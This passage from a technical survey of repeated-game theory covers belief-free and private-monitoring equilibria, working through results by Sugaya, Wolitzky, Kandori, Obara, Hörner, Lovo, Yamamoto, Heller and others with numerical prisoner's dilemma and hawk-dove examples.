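One fixed fine cannot cover refunds in many rounds, so if player 1 exceeds the standard in a round, player 2 stops monitoring him for the rest of the block and charges the same fine whatever he does. Player 1 would then like to defect, and correlated signals give him some idea of when player 2 has stopped monitoring. Sugaya concluded that cooperation has to break down after some histories, and he set out to control when it does.

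A problem called a chain of learning arises if player 1 defects when he thinks player 2's count is high, because his behaviour then reveals his belief about her count. Player 2 learns something about that belief from her own signals about his behaviour, and she may want to use it. Player 1 has to allow for this when he interprets her behaviour, and so on.

Sugaya breaks the chain with deliberately unreliable messages. After each round, player 2 tells player 1 whether she is still monitoring him. Player 1 also estimates her count from his own signals. If the estimate is unusually high, he acts on the message. If it is normal, he usually ignores the message and cooperates, but occasionally acts on it.

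Obeying a wrong message must not harm player 1. When a message arrives garbled, player 2 very probably receives a warning, and she then adjusts his future payoff so that all his actions are equally good for the rest of the block. Whenever player 1 obeys a message, he makes player 2 indifferent among all her actions, so she gains nothing by lying. Doing this often would lower payoffs, but player 1 rarely has to, because he ignores nearly all messages.

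If player 2 does something player 1 did not expect, he could conclude that his estimate of her count was wrong or that she misread one of his messages. The chance of a wrong estimate falls exponentially in T, while the chance of a misread message falls exponentially only in √T. In a long round, a misread message is much more likely, so he does not revise his estimate. Player 2 reasons the same way, and neither player tries to learn from the other's behaviour.

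At this point the players' strategies are only almost optimal, and the closing report makes them exactly optimal. One player reports his record of the block, and the opponent uses it to correct the small remaining differences in his incentives. Either player may turn out to be the reporter, so the prospect of a correction affects both throughout the block. Only one reports, because a player who had already seen part of the other's report might want to lie. To keep the report honest, the opponent compares her own record with what would be expected given his report and fines him in proportion to the square of the difference. Telling the truth minimises his expected fine, and small fines suffice because the corrections are small.

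The players cannot talk, so they must send all these messages through their actions. To send one, a player repeats an action for a number of periods that is large but much smaller than T. The receiver sees only noisy signals of that action. The sender's own signals may lead him to suspect that the message went wrong, and the argument needs this warning. The players' actions and signals also determine which of them reports. The report only summarizes how often each combination of action and signal occurred. The number of yes-or-no messages in it grows with the logarithm of T, so even a full report takes up a negligible part of the block.

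The draft's supplement has 38 more sections, which cover general games and remove the assumption that players can talk. The theorem shows that private signals alone do not prevent patient players from cooperating, but it gives little reason to expect that firms or anyone else would find such strategies.

### How much patience a weak signal requires

The theorems of Matsushima and Sugaya allow signals that are barely informative, but in return the players may have to be extremely patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, worked out how much patience any equilibrium needs. For every Nash equilibrium and every way in which a player might deviate,

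gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

All three quantities are averages over the game that weight earlier periods more heavily. The gain is what the player would earn in the current period by deviating. The variance is that of his payoffs in equilibrium.

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, one takes the change in its probability as a fraction of its original probability, squares it, and averages over signals. If a signal reports an action correctly with probability q, the detectability of a defection is

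(2q − 1)²/[q(1 − q)].

This is 17 at q = 0.95, 0.17 at q = 0.6 and 0.0016 at q = 0.51.

The proof starts from the fact that deterring a deviation requires future payoffs to vary with the signals. They must vary more when the deviation changes the signals less. Each period in which the player is tempted requires new variation, so the variation accumulates. But future payoffs are made up of stage-game payoffs, which have a limited range, and discounting limits how long the variation can be postponed.

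Earlier bounds were derived from one history at a time. An equilibrium can give a player very strong incentives at one history by making much of his future payoff depend on what he does there, but this leaves less to motivate him at other histories. Sugaya and Wolitzky averaged over histories and obtained a bound that grows with 1/√(1 − δ) instead of 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, these terms are 100 and 10,000.

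In the prisoner's dilemma used here, payoffs lie between 0 and 3, so their variance is at most 2.25. The gain from defecting is always 1. The bound then limits the discounted share of periods in which a player can cooperate, as the table shows.

| Signal accuracy q | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3.2% | 36% | no limit |
| 0.505 | 0.8% | 8.9% | 90% |
| 0.501 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 3.6% |

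When detectability is small enough compared with 1 − δ, no player could gain much in the current period by deviating from any equilibrium. In this game, players therefore defect almost all the time.

The bound holds however the signals are distributed among the players, even if a neutral mediator collects all of them and tells each player what to do. It therefore reflects a lack of information in the group as a whole. At moderate accuracy, belief-free equilibrium rules out cooperation for a different reason, its requirement that players be indifferent in every period. For the prisoner's dilemma with q = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that the bound allows an average payoff of up to 1.997 per player, but permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium.

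Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse for public signals that give separate information about each player. If detectability is large compared with 1 − δ and no signal is too rare, the players can get almost any feasible payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. The converse does not cover private signals, so private monitoring may require more patience than the bound suggests.

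All the folk theorems in this section, like the payoff theorem of Ely and colleagues, let δ approach 1 while signal accuracy stays fixed or improves. Detectability then becomes arbitrarily large relative to 1 − δ, so the bound no longer restricts anything. How useful this limit is depends on why δ is high.

If δ is high because the players are patient, the limit is appropriate. But δ also rises when periods become shorter. A firm that reviews its prices daily instead of weekly has a δ closer to 1, but a day's sales also provide less information about a rival's price than a week's. In standard models of signals that arrive continuously, detectability and 1 − δ both shrink in proportion to the length of the period. Their ratio stays the same, so shorter periods don't loosen the bound.

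A similar problem arises in large groups whose members see only a noisy total, such as an industry's output. One firm's deviation changes the total less as the number of firms grows, so more firms may require a higher δ.

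## 2006 to 2023: public signals, more players and unknown payoffs

The folk theorems for general games use strategies that are belief-free only at the start of each block. Other researchers kept strategies that are belief-free in every period and applied them to games with public signals, games with more players, and games in which players do not know each other's payoffs.

### Private strategies under public signals

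A player gains nothing from a private record when the opponent responds only to public signals, so public equilibria remain equilibria even when players can use private records. But Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, showed that players can sometimes do better by also conditioning on their own past actions, which the opponent cannot see.

*Supplement to “Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited”* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) gives the technical details for one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone cooperator suffers badly.

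| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | −6, 2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2, −6 | 0, 0 |

Both players see the same signal, X or Y. Y appears one third of the time when both defect and never when exactly one does. To complete the example, let Y also appear one third of the time when both cooperate.

Suppose first that the players respond only to the public signal. If both are meant to cooperate, a defection by either one rules out Y, so X is evidence of a defection. But X appears two thirds of the time even when both cooperate, and a defection makes it only 1.5 times as likely. By the bound of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, undeserved punishments then reduce each player's payoff by at least 1/(1.5 − 1) = 2, while cooperation is worth only 1. The players cannot avoid this loss by transferring payoff from the defector to the other player, because they cannot tell from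 the signal who defected.

Randomising publicly does not help either. Y becomes incriminating only if a player expects his opponent to defect more than half the time, and then the two payoffs cannot add up to more than 0. Each player can guarantee himself 0 by always defecting, so every perfect public equilibrium gives both players 0, however patient they are.

A player who remembers his own action can learn more from the same signal. If he has just defected and sees Y, he knows that his opponent defected too. Each player can therefore cooperate most of the time but defect with a small probability t, as a test. He ignores the signal unless he defected and saw Y, in which case he defects forever. His opponent also defected and saw Y, so both start the punishment together, and nobody who cooperated is ever punished.

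A player who always cooperates earns (1 − t) − 6t = 1 − 7t. Defecting once gains him (1 − t) + 6t = 1 + 5t on average. It costs him all future cooperation if the opponent happens to be testing and Y appears, which has probability t/3. He is indifferent if

(1 − δ)(1 + 5t) = δ(t/3)(1 − 7t).

At δ = 0.999, the smaller solution is t = 0.0031, and each player gets 0.978. At δ = 0.995, the players must test about 2 per cent of the time and get 0.867. Below about 0.991, the equation has no solution. As δ approaches 1, tests become so rare that the payoff approaches 1.

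In this example, one player can never start punishing while the other still expects cooperation, but this could happen if Y sometimes appeared after a lone defection. Kandori and Obara's two-state strategy, which Kandori classifies as belief-free, handles such cases because each player's best plan does not depend on the other's state. The players randomise in both states. In the good state, a player mostly cooperates but occasionally defects to test his opponent. In the bad state, he mostly defects but occasionally cooperates, and if he sees Y after cooperating, that is evidence that his opponent cooperated too. If Y appears 1 per cent of the time after a lone defection, the linear programs of Ely and colleagues show that very patient players can get about 0.97 each in this way, while public equilibria still give them 0.

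In *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, Obara (2000) had already found a private strategy that beats the best symmetric public equilibrium in a partnership with two public signals. Two signals are too few for the folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues to apply. Public strategies do better with more signals, but Kandori and Obara report in a 2003 draft of *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* that private strategies can still bring gains.

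### Three or more players

With a third player, nobody's payoff depends on one opponent alone, and the payoff sets are no longer rectangles.

Olszewski's prisoner's dilemma can be extended to three players. Each gets 1, plus 2 for every other player who cooperates, minus 1 if he cooperates himself, so each gets 4 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Each player receives a separate signal about each of the others, correct with probability q = 0.95, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9. In this example, a player defects with probability β after one bad signal and 2β after two.

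If player 1 defects, players 2 and 3 each become more likely to defect in the next period. Player 2's defection also hurts player 3, who cannot tell that it was a punishment and responds to it in the period after, which lowers player 1's payoff again. Write k for δ(2q − 1)β, the discounted increase in one player's probability of defecting that a single defection causes. The first round of punishment lowers player 1's payoff by 4k, the second by 4k², and so on, for a total of 4k/(1 − k). He is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if this total equals his gain of 1 from defecting, so k = 1/5 and β = 0.247. Players who overlooked the later rounds would set β at 0.309 and punish too harshly, and everyone would then strictly prefer to cooperate.

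The correct β makes all three players indifferent in every period, whatever anyone has seen, and gives each about 3.89 if they all begin by cooperating. Belief-free play is therefore possible in larger groups. But player 1's expected payoff now depends on the records of both other players, and neither of them can change it without also changing someone else's.

This restricts the payoffs that the group can reach. With almost no noise, any two players can hold the third to 1 or guarantee him 4, but the three payoffs cannot vary separately. For example, players 1 and 2 cannot get 4 each while player 3 gets 1, because player 3 would have to cooperate four thirds of the time.

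In 2007 Yamamoto extended the two-player construction to games with any number of players and obtained efficiency results for them. His 2009 formula for vanishing noise still bounds each player's payoff separately, but it then excludes combinations of payoffs that no pattern of play can produce.

### Letting the latest signals matter

Kandori's weakly belief-free equilibria lose less payoff to punishments than fully belief-free ones, but each player has to use his own signals to estimate the others' latest signals.

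Kandori's example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with cruder signals. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3/2 and the cooperator gets −1/6. The players' signals tend to differ. When both cooperate, they never both see a bad signal. When only one defects, the most likely outcome is that the defector sees a good signal and the cooperator sees a bad one, which happens with probability 1/2.

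Both players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. Because neither remembers anything older, their actions today determine their expected payoffs from today onward. At δ = 0.99, player 1's average payoff is as follows.

| | Player 2 cooperates today | Player 2 defects today |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates today** | 0.6413 | 0.6291 |
| **Player 1 defects today** | 0.6425 | 0.6279 |

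Kandori calls such a table a reduced game. In the corresponding table for Olszewski's strategy, the two rows were identical, so player 1 had no reason to care what player 2 was about to do. Here, as in the game of chicken, he prefers to defect if she is about to cooperate and to cooperate if she is about to defect.

According to the table, he should cooperate if he thinks the probability that she will cooperate is below 0.5007. She will cooperate if her latest signal was good, and the probability of that depends on his own signal and last period's actions.

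| Last period: player 1, player 2 | Probability that she cooperates, if his signal was good | If his signal was bad |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C, D | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| D, C | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| D, D | 0 | 0.67 |

The probability is at most 0.50 after a good signal and at least 0.67 after a bad one, so the rule is optimal whatever she did in earlier periods.

After player 1 defects alone, most likely he sees a good signal and cooperates next, while player 2 sees a bad signal and defects. She gains most of what he loses. This is how the players reach their total of about 1.27. Kandori proves in his *Supplement to “Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring”* (2011) that belief-free strategies cannot reach this total.

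Each player strictly prefers the prescribed action, so the same rule still works if the payoffs, signals or discount factor change slightly. At δ = 0.99 the change must be very slight, because after mutual cooperation and a good signal, the probability is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.5007. The threshold rises to about 0.516 for very patient players, but below δ = 0.98954 it falls under one half and the rule fails.

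Kandori's general method is to look for sets of reduced games that generate each other, as Abreu and colleagues did with sets of payoffs. In each reduced game, the players' latest signals act as private instructions that each is willing to follow. With longer memories, the reduced game also depends on each player's current state. The example shows that these equilibria can be more efficient, but it depends on one player's signal tending to be good when the other's is bad. If a slump hit both firms in a cartel, a firm with bad sales would expect its rival to have bad sales too. The rule would then require both to cut prices, when each would rather do the opposite of the other.

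### Not knowing the opponent's payoffs

In all these games, the players know each other's payoffs. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) dropped this assumption and let the players observe each other's actions perfectly. A player does not know the opponent's type, which is the private information about payoffs that the opponent received before the game.

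In Hörner and Lovo's model, chance selects one game from a table at the start, and the players play it in every period. Player 1 learns the game's row and player 2 its column. A pair of strategies is belief-free if, for every row and column, the strategies that player 1 uses for that row and player 2 uses for that column would be an equilibrium after every history even if both players knew which game they were playing. The players therefore don't need to agree on how likely each game is, or update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

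The concept imposes two conditions on payoffs:

- Individual rationality: each type of each player must get enough that the opponent, without knowing that type, has a single punishment strategy that can hold all of them to their payoffs.
- Incentive compatibility: no type can gain by behaving like another type of the same player, whatever the opponent's type.

Hörner and Lovo proved that all belief-free payoffs meet both conditions. They also proved that sufficiently patient players can reach every payoff in the interior of the set that the conditions define.

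In Hörner and Lovo's construction, players report their types through their actions and then play accordingly. A single report at the start would not be enough, because a player who believed that the opponent had lied might expect the resulting play to be bad for him forever and refuse to go along with it. The players therefore report repeatedly. A player who suspects a lie expects the opponent to correct it at the next report, so he loses less by playing along until then than by deviating and facing a long punishment.

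This robustness gives an informed player a strong bargaining position. In the trust game, player 1 decides whether to trust player 2. With known payoffs and observed actions, player 2's equilibrium payoff can be as low as a value close to 1. Suppose instead that player 1 cannot rule out a spiteful type of player 2, whose payoff is her ordinary payoff minus 100 times player 1's.

The spiteful type can be honest with probability 0.34 in every period. If player 1 trusts her, the ordinary payoffs are 0.68 for him and 2.66 for her, and if he does not, they are 0.66 each. Her spiteful payoff is −65.34 either way, so she gets at least that in equilibrium. Player 1's strategy must also be optimal if he is certain that she is spiteful, so he gets at least the 2/3 he can guarantee himself. Both conditions hold only if the spiteful type's behaviour gives player 2 an ordinary payoff of at least 100 ×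 2/3 − 65.34, or about 1.33. The ordinary type can copy that behaviour, so she gets at least that much.

She gets this even if player 1 thinks the spiteful type is extremely unlikely, and she doesn't have to spend time building a reputation. Hörner and Lovo note that comparable guarantees in ordinary Nash equilibria usually require the informed player to be much more patient than the other. The difference arises because player 1's strategy must be optimal for every belief, including beliefs he would never hold.

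### When no such equilibrium exists

Players who know the payoffs can always repeat a stage-game equilibrium, but this may be impossible when the payoffs are unknown. Hörner and Lovo give an example in which player 1 knows which of two games they are playing and player 2 does not.

| | First game: L | First game: R | Second game: L | Second game: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: U** | 10, −4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
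| **Player 1: D** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 10, −4 |

If player 2 knew the game, she could guarantee herself more than 0 in either one. Her strategy must be optimal even if she is certain of the game, so she must get more than 0 in both. The outcome that pays her −4 can therefore occur at most one fifth of the time, which limits player 1 to

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

in each game. But player 1 can toss a fair coin between U and D in every period, whichever game it is. He then gets 5.5 in the first game when she plays L and 0.5 when she plays R, and the reverse in the second game. His behaviour tells her nothing, so she must play the same way in both. His payoffs in the two games add up to 6, and in at least one of them he gets 3 or more. Since 3 exceeds 2.8, no belief-free equilibrium exists.

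The conflict arises because player 2 can get what she is entitled to only if player 1 reveals which game they are playing, and he does better by hiding it. The conflict disappears if player 2 knows her own payoffs. Some payoffs then always meet both conditions, provided that only player 1 has private information.

When both players have private information, a belief-free equilibrium may not exist even if each knows his own payoffs. In another of Hörner and Lovo's examples, the players can coordinate on either of two outcomes. Each player's ordinary type gets 3 from his favourite and 1 from the other. Each also has a stubborn type who can insist on his favourite almost three quarters of the time against an ordinary opponent. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn, so he must get at least about 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, which requires his favourite outcome to occur at least about five eighths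 of the time. When two ordinary players meet, both outcomes would have to occur that often, which is impossible.

Many games used in economics avoid these problems. In a price war or an auction, a firm can usually hold its rival's profit to zero by setting a very low price or bidding very high, even if it doesn't know the rival's costs or valuations. If the players can also share the market in a way that is profitable for every type, some payoffs satisfy both conditions.

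Hörner and Lovo left open how to define the harshest available punishment with three or more players, because the mathematical result they relied on covers only two. In 2011 they and Tristan Tomala extended the theory to any number of players and more general private information. They also gave conditions on the players' information under which belief-free equilibria exist.

### Learning about the game in private

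Hörner and Lovo's players know their types and see all actions. Stigler's firms have neither advantage, and a firm that enters a new market may not know how its sales respond to a rival's price cut. Yamamoto (2012, *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*) studied two players with private signals who do not know the state of the world, which affects their payoffs, their signals or both. He looked for equilibria in which each player's strategy is optimal whatever the state and the opponent's history.

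This seems to conflict with the precise randomisation that belief-free strategies need. In Olszewski's game at δ = 0.9, the right probability of punishing is 0.617 if signals are 95 per cent accurate and 0.694 if they are 90 per cent accurate. With two signals, no single probability works at both accuracy levels, but a third signal can solve this. For example, a firm might see high, low or very low sales without knowing which of two markets it is in.

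| | High sales | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps to the price, either market | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rival cuts its price, first market | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Rival cuts its price, second market | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

To deter a price cut, the firm must respond in such a way that cutting the price raises its own probability of defecting by 1/(2δ) = 0.556. Let it defect with probability u after low sales and w after very low sales. A price cut raises the chances of these two signals by 0.60 and 0.30 in the first market and by 0.20 and 0.60 in the second, so the conditions are

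0.60u + 0.30w = 0.556 and 0.20u + 0.60w = 0.556.

The solution is u = 0.556 and w = 0.741. If both firms follow this rule, each is indifferent in either market and gets about 1.94. Yamamoto says this room for adjustment is why his equilibria need more signals than the standard examples have.

Extra signals would not help if the discount factor δ were unknown, because the probability of defecting would have to rise by 1/(2δ) for several values of δ at once.

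The firms in this example do not need to learn which market they are in. In other games, the best actions depend on the state, so the players have to adapt. The same strategy can work in every state, because different states produce different signals and therefore different behaviour. In one of Yamamoto's examples, two players contribute to a public good without knowing how much a contribution is worth, and an equilibrium of this kind achieves the efficient outcome.

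His main theorem assumes that each player's signals eventually reveal the state to that player. Patient players can then get the same payoffs as if they had known the state from the start and played a belief-free equilibrium for it. A player may never find out whether the opponent has learned the state, but his strategy is optimal either way. As in Hörner and Lovo's setting, some games have no such equilibrium.

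### Strangers, costly observation and many markets

Satoru Takahashi (2010) used belief-free strategies to study cooperation among strangers. Members of a large population meet a new partner in every period and can see that partner's past actions, but not those of the partner's earlier partners. If someone defected last time, an observer cannot tell whether he was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. This matters under most strategies, because people would have to avoid punishing those who had punished others for good reason.

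Under a version of Olszewski's strategy, people do not need to know why a partner defected. Each person cooperates with a partner who cooperated last time and defects with probability 1/(2δ) against one who defected. At δ = 0.9 this probability is 0.556. Defecting gains a person 1 today but raises the next partner's probability of defecting by 0.556, a discounted loss of 2 × 0.9 × 0.556 = 1. Everyone is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to punish even though the punishment will look like an offence to the next partner.

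Eiichi Miyagawa, Yasuyuki Miyahara and Tadashi Sekiguchi (2008) considered players who can see exactly what others are doing, but only if they pay to look. If player 2 is certain to cooperate, player 1 learns nothing by looking and will not pay, so player 2 can defect unnoticed. For this reason grim trigger fails in its first period, much as it fails under independent private signals. Players must therefore sometimes randomise to make looking worthwhile. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi proved a folk theorem that holds however high the cost of looking is, because patient players need to look only occasionally. If looking costs 5 and a player looks once in 100 periods, the average cost is 0.05 per period.

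In their strategy for firms that compete in several markets, Iwasaki and colleagues divide the markets into two groups. Each bad signal in the second group makes a firm in the cooperative state slightly more likely to start punishing. The firm ignores bad signals in the first group unless every signal in that group is bad, in which case it becomes much more likely to punish. When it punishes, it cuts prices only in the second group.

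Here the firm reviews its rival's behaviour across markets instead of over time. With three markets in the first group and signals that are 70 per cent accurate, honest behaviour produces three bad signals only 2.7 per cent of the time. A rival's first price cut in this group is the most tempting, because the firm will notice it only if the other two signals are also bad. Each further cut makes detection more likely, so a threat that deters the first cut also deters the rest.

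With two markets, the linked strategy never beats running Ely and Välimäki's strategy separately in each, but with six it can. Suppose that in each market mutual cooperation gives a firm 1, mutual defection gives it 0, and defecting gains it 0.1, and that δ = 0.7. At 70 per cent accuracy, the linked strategy gives each firm 0.944 per market, compared with 0.925 from separate strategies. Iwasaki and colleagues calculate gains of between 0.87 and 4.75 per cent across the accuracies at which the linked strategy is an equilibrium, from 64 to 83 per cent. At δ = 0.9 the six-market advantage mostly disappears, although linking enough markets benefits even very patient firms.

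## 2008 to 2026: whether indifferent players would follow the strategy

Belief-free strategies rely on players to punish even though they gain nothing by it. In Olszewski's prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9 and signals that are 95 per cent accurate, a player should cooperate after a good signal and defect with probability 0.617 after a bad one. Both actions give him the same expected payoff, so he would be just as willing to ignore his signals, or to defect after good ones and cooperate after bad ones. He needs to punish bad signals only to maintain his opponent's incentives.

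### A small private taste for defecting

Ordinary mixed equilibria also rely on indifferent players, and John Harsanyi gave the standard defence of them in 1973. He supposed that each player's payoffs include a small random element that only that player observes. The player then almost always strictly prefers one action and takes it, but his behaviour looks random to his opponents. Harsanyi proved that in almost all one-shot games, every equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with these random elements as the elements shrink. Purification is the test of whether a mixed equilibrium is such a limit.

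The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, in which each player goes to the place he prefers with probability 2/3, passes this test. Suppose each player also gets a private bonus for going to his preferred place, equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. If the second player goes to her preferred place with probability p, the first expects 2(1 − p) plus his bonus from going to his own and p from going to the other, so he goes to his own if his bonus exceeds 3p − 2. When both players do this, p is 0.656. With bonuses between −0.01 and 0.01, p is 0.666, and it approaches 2/3 as the bonuses vanish.

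Olszewski's strategy fails the same test. Suppose a player's gain from defecting is 1 + z instead of 1, where z changes every period, is equally likely to be anything between −0.01 and 0.01, and is known only to that player. If player 2 follows the strategy, defecting still lowers player 1's expected future payoff by exactly 1. Player 1 therefore defects if his z is positive and cooperates if it is negative, regardless of his signal.

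| Player 1's latest signal | Probability of defecting under the strategy | Probability of defecting with private shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.617 | 0.5 |

Player 2 has the same reason to ignore her signals. If neither player responds to signals, a defection has no consequences, and both defect in every period. Smaller shocks do not change this, because a player with z = 0.0001 defects as readily as one with z = 0.01.

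In the battle of the sexes, a player makes one comparison, and p adjusts until that comparison yields the required probability. In Olszewski's game, the same comparison would have to yield a different probability for each of the two signals.

### Purification under perfect monitoring

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied Harsanyi's test to Ely and Välimäki's strategies with one period of memory. They assumed perfect monitoring and gave each player an independent private payoff shock in every period. For almost all distributions of the shocks, none of these equilibria is the limit of one-period-memory equilibria of the game with shocks.

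For example, suppose signals are perfect, δ = 0.9, and each player defects with probability 0.2 if the opponent has just cooperated and 0.756 if the opponent has just defected. The difference of 0.556 keeps both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

| Last period: player 1, player 2 | Player 1 defects with probability | Player 2 defects with probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.200 | 0.200 |
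| C, D | 0.756 | 0.200 |
| D, C | 0.200 | 0.756 |
| D, D | 0.756 | 0.756 |

With one period of memory, tomorrow's play depends only on today's actions, so how much player 1 loses by defecting today can vary only with what player 2 does today. She behaves the same way in the first two rows, so he expects the same loss in both, yet he is supposed to defect almost four times as often in the second. If the loss depended strongly on her action, a tiny change in her behaviour could lead him to behave differently in those two rows. But he would then also behave differently in the first and third rows, where he is supposed to behave the same.

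An earlier draft, *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2004), gives an exact condition for a class of these strategies. Players with finite memory can purify such a profile only if their probabilities of cooperating match after every history. The profile in the table violates this condition in its second and third rows, because only the victim of a lone defection punishes it.

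Unlimited memory solves the problem under perfect monitoring. Bhaskar and colleagues show that, with unlimited memory, they can purify any equilibrium in which the players always give both actions positive probability. With shocks between −0.01 and 0.01, player 1 defects with probability 0.2 if player 2's response to a defection lowers his payoff by 1.006, and with probability 0.756 if it lowers his payoff by 0.995. Player 2 therefore has to respond slightly less to a defection that follows (C, D) than to one that follows (C, C). Her behaviour then depends on events two periods old. To give her a reason to behave this way, player 1 must remember events three periods old, and so on without end.

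This repair gives the players a reason to punish, but it requires player 2 to know when player 1 is supposed to punish her. With private signals she does not know this, because she cannot see whether his signal was good or bad.

Other results suggest that limited memory seriously restricts players once payoffs are slightly private. In later work on games where players observe everything, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris found that if at most one player stays for the long run, all purifiable equilibria are Markov, meaning that players ignore past events that no longer affect payoffs. For private monitoring, Heller cites a 2012 theorem in which Marcin Pęski showed that players can only play stage-game equilibria if there are payoff shocks, memory is finite and the set of signals is sufficiently rich.

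### Invasion by defectors

Heller's own objection uses an evolutionary argument instead of payoff shocks. He considers a large population whose members meet in pairs to play the repeated game, and supposes that strategies with higher payoffs spread. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and earns strictly more against any other best reply than that other strategy earns against itself. Neutral stability weakens the second condition, requiring only that the strategy earn at least as much.

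Suppose everyone follows Olszewski's strategy, and then a few people start to defect in every period. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Against Olszewski's strategy | Against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Olszewski's strategy** | 1.938 | 0.531 |
| **Permanent defection** | 1.938 | 1.000 |

Defectors earn as much as the other players do against non-defectors, and more than the other players do against defectors. If defectors make up 1 per cent of the population, they average 1.929 and the others 1.924. They therefore spread, and their advantage grows with their numbers. Once everyone defects, any other behaviour lowers a player's payoff. In a population that plays grim trigger under perfect monitoring, by contrast, a defector gets only 1.2 from most encounters, while the others get 2.

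The general proof is similar. In a belief-free equilibrium, the optimal actions in each period do not depend on the history. Suppose the invaders ignore the history and play a symmetric equilibrium of the stage game restricted to these actions. They do as well against the existing players as the existing players do against each other, because they use only optimal actions. Against another invader, they do at least as well as an existing player would. So a belief-free equilibrium can be evolutionarily stable only if it is trivial, meaning that the players choose stage-game equilibria regardless of the history.

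Neutral stability is a weaker requirement, so the invaders need a strict advantage to violate it. In the prisoner's dilemma they get one by defecting together. In games where players want to choose different actions, such as hawk-dove, they can use old signals to coordinate. Suppose two invaders each choose hawk or dove with probability 1/2, and their signals are 95 per cent accurate and independent. Each invader has a 0.25 probability of playing dove and seeing a hawk. This happens to both at once with probability only 0.0006, because both signals must be wrong, whereas two independent events with probability 0.25 would coincide with probability 0.0625. If each invader plays hawk more often in a later period after this event, they clash less often. Heller uses this idea to prove that in almost all games with informative signals, no non-trivial belief-free equilibrium is neutrally stable.

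Even neutral stability may be too strict a test. A version of rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium that fails it, although average behaviour in a population can converge to that equilibrium. Heller therefore proposes a milder test, which rejects an equilibrium only if a series of successful invasions leads from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. Every non-trivial belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma fails this test too. Players who defect whenever the equilibrium makes defection optimal can take over, and permanent defectors can then replace them. In most known equilibria, permanent defectors can take over directly. The result also holds for coordination games and many public-good games, and Heller sketches how to extend it to Matsushima's review blocks and Sugaya's construction. For hawk-dove games with private monitoring, the milder test is inconclusive because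 nobody knows whether the repeated game has an evolutionarily stable strategy.

The belief-based equilibria of Bhaskar and Obara also fail the milder test, because permanent defection is one of the player's best replies and so defectors can invade. Yet these equilibria have a simple purification, as Heller notes, so a strategy can survive private payoff shocks and still be open to invasion.

Heller's argument is most persuasive for conventions in large groups, such as Takahashi's strangers who change partners every period. It is weaker for two particular firms, since neither belongs to a population in which more successful rivals replace it. The process it describes is also slow at first, because when defectors are 1 per cent of the population, their advantage is less than 0.005 per period.

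Sugaya and Takahashi showed in 2013, however, that generically only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in the monitoring structure. Heller combines the two results and suggests that permanent defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust to small changes in both monitoring and opponents' behaviour.

### Not knowing how patient the opponent is

Uncertainty about patience undermines indifference in the same way as a payoff shock. In Olszewski's game with q = 0.95, the probability of punishing that keeps player 1 indifferent is 0.617 if player 1's discount factor δ is 0.9, 0.585 if it is 0.95 and 0.561 if it is 0.99. Player 2 has to choose this probability without observing δ.

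Blackwell equilibrium strategies are optimal at every sufficiently high δ. Cavounidis and colleagues named the equilibria after David Blackwell, who introduced the criterion for single decision-makers in 1962. One reason they study them is that a player may represent a group, such as a firm or a political party, whose members differ in patience, and every sufficiently patient member can support the equilibrium strategy.

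Their proof compares two actions between which a player is indifferent. Let d₀ be the difference between the two actions in today's expected payoff, d₁ the resulting difference in the next period's, and so on. He is indifferent if

d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + … = 0.

For Olszewski's strategy, the left side is 1 − 2(2q − 1)βδ, which is zero at only one value of δ. A sum of this form can be zero throughout an interval, however short, only if all the differences are zero. This requires d₀ to be zero, meaning that the two actions give the same payoff today, which never happens in the prisoner's dilemma.

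Now suppose that signals are conditionally independent. Until the first period in which anyone randomises or responds to his history, everyone follows a fixed plan, so no player can learn anything about the others' histories from his signals. A player who randomises or responds to his signals in that period must therefore be indifferent between actions at all high discount factors at once. This is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma, so no such period exists. Play therefore never depends on signals, and both players always defect.

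The result covers games in which two actions can never give a player the same payoff today unless everyone plays a fixed action. Hawk-dove is not one of these games, and Cavounidis and colleagues construct a Blackwell equilibrium for the version below, with independent signals that are 90 per cent accurate.

| | Player 2: hawk | Player 2: dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: hawk** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1: dove** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

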